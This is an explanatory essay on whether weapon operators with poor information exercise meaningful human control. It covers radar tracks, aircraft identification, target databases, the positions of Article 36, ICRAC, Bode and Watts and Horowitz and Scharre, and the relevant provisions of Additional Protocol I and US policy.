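# Human control of weapons when the operator has poor information

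## What an operator sees and what human control is meant to require

Human control of weapons is the principle that a person, not a machine, should decide when a weapon fires and at what. Governments, armed forces and campaigners mostly argue about it in connection with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. But the principle has a problem older than these weapons, because someone who decides about a target needs to know roughly what it is, and operators often don't. The known cases range from Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, to an elementary school in Minab, Iran, hit in February 2026.

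People disagree about cases in which an operator uses a weapon with little information. Some hold that the operator never controlled the weapon at all. Others answer that control in war has always consisted of judgement on limited information. A third group would rather rely on tested machines than on the operator. To assess these views, we need to know what the operator sees when deciding.

### From echo to track

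A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The delay between pulse and echo gives the range. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km a second, so an echo that arrives 133 microseconds after the pulse has made a round trip of 40 km, and the object is 20 km away. The antenna's direction gives the bearing. To find height, the radar must also measure the angle between the beam and the horizon. An object 20 km away and 10 degrees up is about 3,500 metres high, and an error of half a degree in that angle changes the calculated height by about 170 metres. Many search radars do not measure height, so the crew must get it from another radar or from the aircraft's own equipment.

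A single radar echo appears as a dot. On the next sweep, a computer looks for a new dot close to where the old one should have moved, joins the two, and works out speed and course from the distance and time between them. If the dot has moved 1,950 metres in ten seconds, the object is flying at 195 metres a second, or about 380 knots. The computer works out the rate of climb from successive height readings in the same way, but small errors in height can make that rate badly wrong. If two readings ten seconds apart are each off by 170 metres in opposite directions, a level aircraft will appear to be climbing or diving at 34 metres a second. Software reduces these errors by averaging over many readings, but this also delays the detection of a real climb.

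The chain of dots, with a number attached, is called a track. Operators use these numbers to talk about tracks, and ships use them to pass tracks to one another. The computer sometimes joins the wrong dots, for instance when two aircraft cross, and then one aircraft's history continues under the other's number. Even a perfect track doesn't identify the aircraft, because the calculation is the same whoever is aboard. A speed of 380 knots fits both a climbing airliner and a fighter flying well below its top speed. The strength of the echo is a poor guide to size, because it changes with the angle at which the radar beam hits the aircraft.

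### Adding an identity

An aircraft's identity has to come from somewhere else, and by custom the aircraft has to supply it. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the Vincennes, the burden of proof has been on the aircraft for years, and one that fails to prove itself friendly will almost certainly end up as a target.

The quickest proof of identity is IFF, identification friend or foe. The ship sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. Silence proves very little, because an enemy, a neutral, and a friend with a broken set or an outdated code all fail to answer. Civil aircraft carry a related device, the transponder, which replies with a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control and usually the aircraft's height. Newer transponders also broadcast identity and position without being queried. A civil reply is good evidence of a civil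 aircraft, but military aircraft carry civil transponders too. An operator or a computer can also attach a reply to the wrong track, because the ship receives replies from every aircraft in the beam.

The crew can also compare a track with airline timetables and a map of civil air corridors. This fails when a flight leaves late, when the timetable is in another time zone, or when nobody has sent the ship the current plan. An attacker can also fly down a civil corridor. The aids to classification listed by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, include whether a track started from a known threat location and whether it is keeping to a published route. An airliner following a published route from an airfield that fighters also use looks like a threat by the first test and a civilian flight by the second.

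The crew can also call the aircraft on emergency frequencies. Since they don't know whom they are calling, they describe the aircraft by its position, course and speed. An airline pilot may be busy with a controller on another frequency, or may hear the call and not realise that it concerns him. The remaining check is sight, which is the most convincing but usually the last to become available. Even on a clear day, a 50-metre airliner 20 km away looks about as wide as a match head seen from a metre away.

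Operators can also misidentify targets they see at close range. The Naval Institute's article describes the night of 11 July 1943 off Sicily, when 144 American transports carrying 2,000 paratroopers flew a few hundred feet above an American beachhead, shortly after a German raid. General Patton had ordered that all units be told when and where the transports would come, but some never received the warning. The transports flew in the agreed corridor and showed the agreed amber lights. Gunners ashore and on ships could clearly see the exhaust flames, but they opened fire with more than 5,000 guns. They destroyed 23 of the aircraft and badly damaged 37, and 229 paratroopers were killed, wounded or missing. According to the article, the gunners would probably have fired even if they had all been warned, because they had been through two days of air attacks. That is a guess, though Eisenhower's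 remarks afterwards lend it some support.

### A hundred seconds

Suppose a ship first detects an aircraft 20 km away, flying straight at it at 380 knots (195 metres a second). The aircraft will be overhead in a little over 100 seconds.

The crew can't use all of them. Say the captain wants to stop an attacker no closer than 5 km, with a missile that flies at 700 metres a second. The missile needs about seven seconds to get there, and the aircraft covers another 1.4 km in that time, so the order has to come while it is still 6.4 km out. That is about 70 seconds after the first contact. Now spend them. An antenna that turns once every five seconds needs perhaps four turns, or 20 seconds, to give a steady speed and course. A radio challenge might take ten seconds to speak, plus fifteen to wait for an answer, and doing this on the civil frequency and then on the military one uses 50. The time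 is gone, and nobody has opened the timetable. (The figures for the missile, the antenna and the radio are round assumptions, but more generous ones would not change the picture much.)

On a real ship, several people make these checks at once. This saves time, but the captain hears the results in pieces from different people and has to trust that they all refer to the same track.

How much of the work the operator does also depends on warning time. The Cove describes three modes for air defence systems. In manual mode, the operator assesses the threat himself. In semi-automatic mode, the system works out how to hit whatever meets preset criteria, and the operator makes the final decision. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets those criteria unless the operator intervenes. A commander might choose semi-automatic mode for aircraft in a crowded sky and automatic mode for cruise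 missiles, which give less warning.

### The record of a building

A building stays where it is, so the clock is usually kinder. What the person who launches the weapon can see is usually less.

Armed forces keep a target database, the official set of records on sites they may attack. A record typically holds an identifying number, coordinates, a description of what the site is for, the images and reports that support that description, an estimate of the danger to civilians nearby, and the date of the last review. Armed forces also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and embassies. In outline, in the American system, intelligence analysts compile the record and other intelligence staff check the evidence for it. Planners and lawyers then assess whether an attack would serve the campaign and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, which are the force's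 own orders on when its members may fire and at what. A commander approves the target, and a unit receives the order to strike it.

Details of the current procedure are not public. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the only public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report of June 2026. The new text keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

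The order that reaches a ship or an aircrew omits most of the record. It gives the crew coordinates, a weapon, a fuse setting and a time. The crew of a ship launching a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away cannot see the target. A pilot may have a camera, but the roof of a barracks can look much like the roof of a school. To check the target properly, the crew would have to repeat the analysts' work without the analysts' sources and before the scheduled strike. So they rely on the people earlier in the chain, who rely on the record.

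The date of the last review therefore matters. A record that was accurate when an analyst wrote it can become false later, when a wall goes up and a building changes hands. The no-strike list protects a school only if someone has put the school on it, and if both lists rely on the same old images, comparing them will not reveal the error. Bloomberg reported that some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag discrepancies for a person to review. This implies that such a comparison was not yet routine.

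### Four faults

"Poor information" covers several quite different situations, and it helps to keep them apart.

- Information can be missing: nobody on the firing side has it. The aircraft gives no reply and is in cloud.
- It can be wrong: the operator has a definite answer, and the answer is false. The database lists a military building, and the building is now something else.
- Someone else on the same side can hold it without passing it on, as with the gun crews off Sicily who never got Patton's warning.
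- It can be present and correct, and the people looking at it can misread it.

The defenders at Pearl Harbor misread accurate information. They correctly detected incoming aircraft and knew that American B-17 bombers were due in Hawaii that morning, so when the Japanese attackers first appeared, the defenders took them for the B-17s. When the real B-17s arrived during the attack, American batteries fired on them although the bombers were visible from the ground.

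The Cove article uses two broader terms, "information-saturated" and "information-starved" crews. These fit misreading and absence well enough, but neither covers the wrong record, because a crew that has one doesn't feel overloaded or short of information.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Intercepted enemy radio traffic indicated that fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Some of the information was wrong or misread, and his account doesn't establish which. It does show that agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it feels like. If the intercepts had already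 led everyone to expect an enemy on that slope, the reports from the snipers and the machine-gun team may not have been independent confirmation.

The difference between misread, missing and false information matters for any rule that puts a person in charge of firing a weapon. An attentive operator can catch a misreading and can hold fire when information is missing, but cannot tell from a false record alone that it is false.

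### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates the debate, comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy by the British campaign group Article 36. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that once an unmanned aircraft could find a target and report it to a supervisor, it would be "only a small technical step" to let it fire based on its own sensor data. Ministers meanwhile told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* questioned what that promise meant. It argued that having a human somewhere in the process can't be enough, because any weapon people imagine would have some parameters set by a human. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements.

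Of Article 36's requirements for human control, information matters most here. The operator and others responsible for planning the attack need adequate information about the context of the target area, why any specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A person must also take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 adds that this list may not be complete, and that control stops being meaningful when an autonomous weapon makes several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

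The requirement depends mostly on the word "adequate", which the paper does not define. The captain of the ship with 70 seconds knows exactly why the track has been suggested as a target. It is closing, it has not replied, and it came from a suspect airfield. Without a definition, it is unclear whether that information is adequate. The building is a harder case, because a planner with a complete but outdated record has an answer under every heading, but one of the answers is false. Article 36 was writing about machines that might leave people out, and it did not say how good the information must be when people are fully involved.

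Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credited Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control", found no agreed definition, and warned that it could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They noted that some people treat it as a design principle that helps forces keep to the existing laws of war, while others treat it as a new requirement on top of those laws. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, raised the question of what is to be controlled. Article 36 meant individual attacks, but people had begun to use the term without specifying that, and it could as easily refer to weapon systems or their critical functions.

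Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to all three requirements. She argues that accountability comes after the attack and has no effect on how the weapon behaves. In her view, requiring a human action removes the speed that makes autonomy worth having, and the information requirement adds nothing because the law of armed conflict already requires it.

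That last objection seems only partly right. The law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to verify the target, meaning those practically possible at the time, so the duty shrinks when little is possible. "Adequate", read naturally, sets a minimum that does not drop when the sensors fail. An operator with a bare track and a minute to decide might satisfy the legal duty and still fall short of Article 36's standard.

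### The American wording

The United States uses a different phrase in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The phrase dates back to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the revision kept the phrase, and that it had been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw keeping it as a missed chance to clear up old ambiguities.

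No formal definition of "appropriate" exists. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on circumstances such as the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the system might fail. On that approach, 70 seconds and a bare track are among the circumstances that determine the standard, so they don't put an engagement outside it.

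The directive is more specific about the operator's interface. So that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets, the interface must be readily understandable to a trained person, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements concern the weapon rather than what the operator knows about the target. Other provisions bear on that knowledge. They require those who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and they call for data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover a target database.

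This wording dates from 2023. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days, and in late July Just Security still described the update as pending.

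## The case that a poorly informed operator does not control the weapon

Under the American wording, a captain who fires at a track after 70 seconds, knowing only its speed and height, may still have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. Critics of such engagements think the captain caused the launch but never controlled the weapon. They argue that controlling an act requires understanding what the act is, and a captain with so little information doesn't know whether firing will destroy a fighter or an airliner.

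### The light and the button

The usual illustration is a person in a closed room who presses a button whenever a light goes on, and each press launches a missile. Nothing launches without this person, who is free to refuse, so the arrangement satisfies a rule that a human must take the final action. But the person receives no information about the target. If an engineer disconnected the light from the radar and wired it to a random timer, the person would go on pressing the button as before.

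That suggests a test for harder cases, which is whether the operator would have acted differently if the target had been something else. The person in the room always fails it. A captain looking at a track does better, because a speed of 380 knots rules out a helicopter, and the captain might well have held fire at 90 knots. The track works like a few extra lights on the wall. But it doesn't distinguish a climbing airliner from a slow fighter, and whether the attack is lawful usually depends on that difference. The captain would have pressed the button in either case. The argument therefore applies even to a captain who knows something about the target, as long as the captain doesn't know the fact that determines lawfulness.

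Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at the UN talks on these weapons, took something close to this example as a starting point. In their account, pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control. They count accurate information about the result sought, the technology, and the setting in which it will operate among the key elements of control. Article 36, where Moyes was managing partner, had already said in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) that controlling an attack can include predicting its outcome. A captain who can't say whether an attack will bring down an airliner has not predicted its outcome in any useful sense.

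Roff and Moyes, though, write about what *enhances* control, and they treat where to draw the line as a political question. If control comes in degrees, a poorly informed operator has less of it, but not necessarily none. Anyone who claims the operator has none would need to set a threshold and give a reason for placing it above what the captain knows.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "control" for both the ability to direct a weapon and the ability to exercise judgement over its use. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes an expert archer who senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. She controls the arrow because she knows what will affect its flight. But suppose she shoots at dusk and kills a friend she took for a deer. She controlled where the arrow went but not whom it killed. A passage quoted in *Regulating human control over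 autonomous systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction: an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgement over the use of force by reflexively approving whatever the weapon recommends. The critics care about this judgement, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which argues that the rules of war on sparing civilians presuppose human judgement specific to the context.

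### Full awareness

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, or ICRAC, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, set the threshold very high in 2014. It named three minimum conditions for meaningful control, which ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* spell out:

- The commander or operator has "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and can perceive and react to anything that has changed since the planning of the attack, including whether the target is still a legitimate one.
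- The person takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about what the targets are, whether attacking them is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might follow by side effect or by accident.
- There is a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

The captain with 70 seconds does not meet the first condition and probably does not meet the second. A ship's crew launching a cruise missile at coordinates does not meet the first at all.

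If "full" is taken literally, nobody in any war meets such standards, which has led to the objection that they would forbid ordinary weapons. Just Security gave the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide.

A planner who relies on an outdated record fails ICRAC's first condition, which seems right, but he can't tell from the record that he has failed it. As an instruction to operators, the condition therefore stops a captain who knows he is in doubt, but not a planner who is confident and wrong. It can still be used afterwards to judge the attack or the institution that kept the record. In a report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote that many substantive issues remained about what would make control truly "meaningful".

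### Twenty-eight air defence systems

The argument so far has been about imagined operators. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Hertfordshire University looked for real ones. They thought the UN debate focused too much on future machines, when dozens of states had been running partly automatic air defences since the 1970s and 1980s. They catalogued 28 such systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons that protect a ship or base, eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. They deliberately included two systems, the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had described as apparently within the bounds of meaningful human control.

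Each entry describes which parts of finding, selecting and attacking a target the machine performs, and how upgrades have changed this. Where they could, Bode and Watts also gave two rough indicators of the operator's position: how many targets the system can track and engage at once, and how long it takes in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. For several of the short-range systems that time is about six seconds, less than it takes to speak a radio challenge. The Russian S-400, a wide-area system, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once.

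Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite. The figures come from public material, much of it manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts warn that makers tend to play up autonomy to customers and play it down before bodies like the UN. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, and a system that can fire automatically may seldom do so. Bode and Watts also don't dwell on the fact that the shortest times don't necessarily apply when a target's identity is in doubt. The six-second figure describes the machine, and it matters most against fast, low missiles, which nobody is likely to confuse with an airliner.

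In addition to the catalogue, Bode and Watts studied five incidents in which air defences destroyed airliners or friendly military aircraft. They conclude from both that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, it lacks significance, because the operator is formally in charge but cannot deliberate, given the speed, the complexity of the task and the demands of the job. Second, it has come to mean less over time, as successive upgrades have each moved a little more of the decision to the machine.

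Bode and Watts borrow a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from a person who deliberates about each target to a program that attacks by itself. Between these extremes, the operator either approves each shot, as in the semi-automatic mode of air defence systems, or can only veto it, as in the automatic mode. Bode and Watts argue that time pressure turns approval into a veto. An operator who has a few seconds to approve, and no independent reason to refuse, is in practice letting the machine proceed.

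Drawing on research into how people work with machines, Bode and Watts argue that automation can also make the operator's information worse. An operator who tracks and sorts targets by hand builds up a picture of the sky in the process. When a computer does this work, the operator monitoring it either has too little to do and stops paying attention, or suddenly has too much to do, and in both cases may not know how the machine reached its answer. More data would not necessarily fix the problem, because an operator can have plenty of data and still not understand the situation.

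### What the operator would have to know

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for control over a particular attack:

- The operator understands how the system works and selects targets, including its known weaknesses, such as a tendency to put certain tracks in the wrong category.
- The operator understands the situation well enough.
- The operator can scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it too readily. This includes having sources of information other than the system's own output.

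They add that the operator must be able to abort. Their second condition uses "sufficient" where ICRAC uses "full". This makes the condition easier to defend but harder to apply, because they don't say how much is sufficient.

The condition about scrutiny is the most useful of these for cases of poor information, because one can check before anything goes wrong whether the operator has a source that could contradict the screen. A captain has several if there is time to call the aircraft, look up the timetable or ask another ship. A crew that has received only coordinates, a weapon and a time has none, so that arrangement would fail the condition even if the record happened to be right.

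Earlier work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross treated control as a combination of elements. As Bode and Watts read SIPRI (2020), designers can limit what a weapon attacks, commanders can limit where and for how long it operates, and operators can supervise it. Bode and Watts accept all of these but object to letting the limits on design and place make up for an operator who can't deliberate. They consider the moment of use decisive. Their incidents show that limits on design and place failed to prevent some terrible mistakes, but don't prove that the moment of use is decisive, which is a judgement about what control is for.

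### A standard that nobody announced

Bode and Watts's most ambitious claim is about norms, by which they mean shared understandings of what is appropriate. They argue that states kept buying, upgrading and using systems that left the operator with little more than a few seconds and a veto, and this came to seem normal even though no government had declared that it amounted to human control. They fear that a requirement for "meaningful human control" in a treaty would carry this reduced meaning.

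Bode and Watts cite a British minister who assured parliament in 2014 that a human authorised every release of weapons, including with the Phalanx, which finds its own targets. The assurance did not cover what that person knew. Bode and Watts say a 1987 US law requires an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences may fire, but that nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thinks forces can satisfy it with little more than a "warm body" at the control station. Bode and Watts also borrow the writer Mike Ryder's harsher description of the human as "ethical cover" for what is really a mechanical act.

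There is better evidence that the operator's role has shrunk than that states have accepted the smaller role as a general standard. Bode and Watts infer acceptance mostly from conduct and silence, but governments may have stayed silent because they regard last-second defence against missiles as a special case with no bearing on other weapons. All five incidents ended in disaster, so they show how operators fail but not how often they fail, or how often people using the same equipment held fire and the event went unreported.

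### Limits built into the screen

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, considers systems in which AI finds and proposes targets and a person makes the final choice. She argues that such systems limit how the operator thinks, what the operator can know, and how much time the operator has, and that these limits together reduce the operator's capacity to act as a moral agent.

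Schwarz disputes the idea that a weapon is a neutral tool that leaves its user's judgement untouched. That may be roughly true of a rifle, which she contrasts with ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that was meant to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than people can by hand. The system lists "objects of interest", and the operator chooses from them. Army officials stressed that the human decides, but Schwarz replies that the machine has by then done most of the selecting, leaving the person with limited options and little time. She adds that with neural networks, people can specify the result they want without being able to follow how the system reaches it.

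An operator who works from such a list can reject an item on it but can't easily notice what is wrong with the list. The captain with a bare track knows that the identity is missing, whereas an operator who sees a label on the screen may mistake a guess for a fact.

Schwarz's argument is philosophical, and she does not measure how operators behave with and without these tools. Her argument could also apply too widely. Radar shapes what a sailor sees, as the plotting table did before it. If that were enough to defeat control, nobody would have controlled an air battle since 1940. Her case is strongest where the operator can't check the evidence behind the display, which brings it close to Bode and Watts's condition about scrutiny.

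### The loop as a legal test

Dissatisfaction with the human at the button comes from within the military as well as from campaigners and academics. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army major and military lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop asking whether a human is "in the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds four faults with the phrase. The loop is hard to define. The phrase sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement. It draws attention away from people who shaped the decision earlier, and so encourages officials to add a person at the end. It also poorly describes the relation between people and complex machines.

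He illustrates the first fault with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but only supervises if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. The second fault matters most for poor information, because the person pressing a button at every light is "in the loop" by any ordinary reading.

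DiNapoli would make meaningful human control the guiding standard of the department's AI policy for developing, selecting and engaging targets, with different means of control at different stages. He believes American practice already comes close to this, though in a disjointed way. Including target development matters because he sees a gap in the rules there. A standard that covered it could apply to the people who compile a record as well as the crew that receives the coordinates. ICRAC also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but DiNapoli is proposing a policy for a force that intends to use AI widely, and he might not accept ICRAC's requirement of "full" awareness.

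### Two things one might conclude

If an operator who doesn't know what the target is doesn't control the attack on it, one possible conclusion is that forces should hold fire until they have better information. ICRAC's conditions lead to this conclusion, as do those of Bode and Watts, who want theirs included in international law. Forces can sometimes buy better information. Bode and Watts cite an upgrade to the French Crotale system that added an infrared camera, which its maker says lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Giving operators a real chance to question a machine is further off. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian research into defence software, observes that people cannot meaningfully override a decision they cannot inspect. It sets 2029–2030 as the target for testing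 override and abort mechanisms with operators in realistic conditions.

Accepting this conclusion has drawbacks, which differ from case to case. If the target is a building that will still be there next week, waiting for another look often does little harm. For the ship with 70 seconds, a rule against firing at unidentified tracks means accepting that some of those tracks will be attackers.

The other conclusion is that forces assessing the danger to civilians should stop counting the operator as a safeguard, unless that person has the knowledge and time to catch mistakes. This conclusion doesn't address when to fire. Bode and Watts's findings support it at least as well as they support the demand for better information. Bode and Watts concede that training won't solve every problem and that human control over specific attacks will always have limits. An article from the Center for Ethics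 and the Rule of Law, by one of the people who developed the idea of meaningful human control, says that the idea was always about the processes and rules people create and never required somebody to push a button for every engagement.

The two conclusions can conflict. A navy that wants better-informed decisions might add a confirmation step before launch. If the officer who confirms sees the same track as the officer who asked, the step adds no information, but the next inquiry will find that two people approved the attack. Neither conclusion favours handing the decision to a machine. An operator who can't tell an airliner from a fighter may be a poor safeguard, but a computer working from the same speed and height has no more information.

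## The case that judgement on limited information is still control

Defenders of current practice think these critics ask too much. They argue that if a captain who fires at a bare track has no control, then neither does a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see, and armed forces have rarely controlled their weapons. Horowitz and Scharre argued along these lines in 2015, when they tried to derive a definition of meaningful control from how people already use weapons.

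### How people already fight

In ground combat, a commander may send a squad into a building to kill enemy fighters. The senior officer who set the rules of engagement had time to think, and perhaps the local commander who approved the raid did too. The soldier who enters a room has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person inside is a combatant. Horowitz and Scharre ask which of these decisions is the point of human control, and answer only that each is significant.

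A pilot who fires at an enemy fighter beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer then guides the missile. A pilot who bombs a fixed target on a planned mission may not have chosen or identified it, because lawyers, staff and commanders did that earlier. If a threat appears during the mission, the same pilot may have to decide alone and quickly. When the pilot is supporting troops, a controller on the ground may make the main decision.

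At sea, commanders rely heavily on computers to find and identify targets, especially at long range. The survey also covers air defences in automatic mode, which people control by setting the rules for their use, deciding when to switch them on, and watching in case they need to switch them off.

Horowitz and Scharre find meaningful control in all of these cases. The pilot who fires beyond visual range is the most relevant case here, because that pilot has the same kind of information as the captain. They argue that judgement separates the pilot from someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on. The pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and decides whether this attack is lawful and appropriate.

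The survey describes typical engagements but doesn't report how often the people in them judge correctly. It also can't prove that these people have control, because Horowitz and Scharre assume that a practical definition must not exclude weapons that forces use without controversy. One of their footnotes fits poorly with that assumption. It cites the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 as a real example of a failure for which perhaps nobody was accountable, yet Patriot is the kind of defensive system that the survey counts as controlled.

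### Three components and a catapult

From the survey, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, "given what they know about the target, the weapon, and the context".
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

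Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to the "full" awareness that ICRAC demanded in 2014. Article 36 did not define "adequate", but they define it as enough information for a person to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. No single person needs all the information. A pilot may rely on the people who chose the target, who are then responsible for that choice, though Horowitz and Scharre add that the pilot may not trust them blindly.

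One objection to ICRAC's standard is that people have fought without perfect, current knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. No one can call back a thrown rock either, so requiring a way to abort an attack would exclude some of the oldest weapons. Governments would be unlikely to adopt such a standard. More importantly, if the catapult, the howitzer and the autonomous weapon all fail it, the standard doesn't identify what is new about autonomy or give a reason to worry about autonomous weapons in particular.

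This argument works well against the claim that autonomous weapons take away control that people used to have, but less well against someone who thinks the older practice was also bad. Bode and Watts, for instance, criticise air defences that have been in service for decades. The catapult is also a slightly odd comparison for a captain with an unidentified track, because a crew besieging a city knew they were aiming at an enemy's wall, even if they didn't know exactly where the stone would land or who was behind the wall.

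Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, restated the argument in a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He described a pilot who believes an enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches a missile at it. After some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. The radar might be on the roof of a school. Forces have used such missiles since the 1980s, and Horowitz thinks the law requires the same human responsibility for them as for a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon.

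Schneider asked what good such rules are if the people at the top ignore them. Horowitz answered that this would be a problem with the Pentagon obeying the law, not with autonomous weapons in particular. That seems right, but it means his case depends on the law being good enough and on people following it. His case is also about responsibility, and the pilot may have to answer for hitting a school even with no way of knowing it was there.

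### A ban in disguise

Some campaigners for meaningful control want people to control each attack as it happens. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*), Wood (2026) calls this demand a ban in disguise, because no weapon that operates unsupervised after launch could meet it. Wood acknowledges that the campaigners also call openly for a ban. The demand would rule out many anti-missile defences that few people object to. It might even rule out a shell that scatters smaller charges, if each impact counted as a separate attack.

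Wood's more important claim for cases of poor information is that a mistake doesn't mean the user lacked control. Someone who fires blindly into the air doesn't control where the bullets land, but does control the gun, and is using that control negligently and criminally. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians may be inside. If civilians die, the soldier still controlled the grenade. Wood does require users to be competent, which means knowing a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to limit what it might do.

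On this account, the captain with the bare track controls the missile even if it hits an airliner.

On Wood's account, a person firing blindly is also in control, so a rule that required only this sort of control would forbid very little. Whatever stops the captain from firing on a guess must come from elsewhere, mainly from the law on how careful an attacker must be.

Wood does deny control in one kind of case, where people stop judging for themselves and defer to a machine's recommendations. A strike that a person approved from a computer's list may therefore not be under human control, even though a tank-hunting weapon that nobody supervises can be. Wood doesn't discuss records written by people, but a planner who trusts a database entry simply because it is in the database seems in much the same position.

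### What the law asks of an attacker

The main treaty is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. These of its rules bear most directly on poor information:

- Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.
- Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a school, house or other normally civilian place is helping the enemy's military action must presume that it is not.
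- Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time (WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces the declaration). Similarly, the usual test of a decision is whether a reasonable commander with the same information and time would have concluded that the target was military. What investigators discover afterwards doesn't count against the commander.

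The presumption in Article 52 gives limited protection against bad information. It helps when an attacker knows that a building is normally a school but is unsure whether soldiers are using it. A planner whose record wrongly lists the school as a barracks has no doubt, so the presumption does not apply and only the duty to verify could catch the error.

The captain at sea is in a different legal position because Article 49 limits these rules to fighting that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), a restatement of the law by experts and not a treaty, adds that if there is doubt whether a ship or aircraft exempt from attack is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. The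 manual's explanation refers to craft that appear to be entitled to exemption. A bare track doesn't show what kind of craft it is, so it is uncertain whether the presumption covers it.

### The American position

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. American forces follow the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which in July 2023 reversed its position on doubt about civilian status. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from West Point's Lieber Institute, traces the change. The 2015 edition said customary law, which binds states through their general practice, contained no presumption of civilian status. One reason it gave, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recall in their post, was that a presumption might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians.

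Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders must honestly believe the target is military, and may not attack on "mere speculation". But the manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

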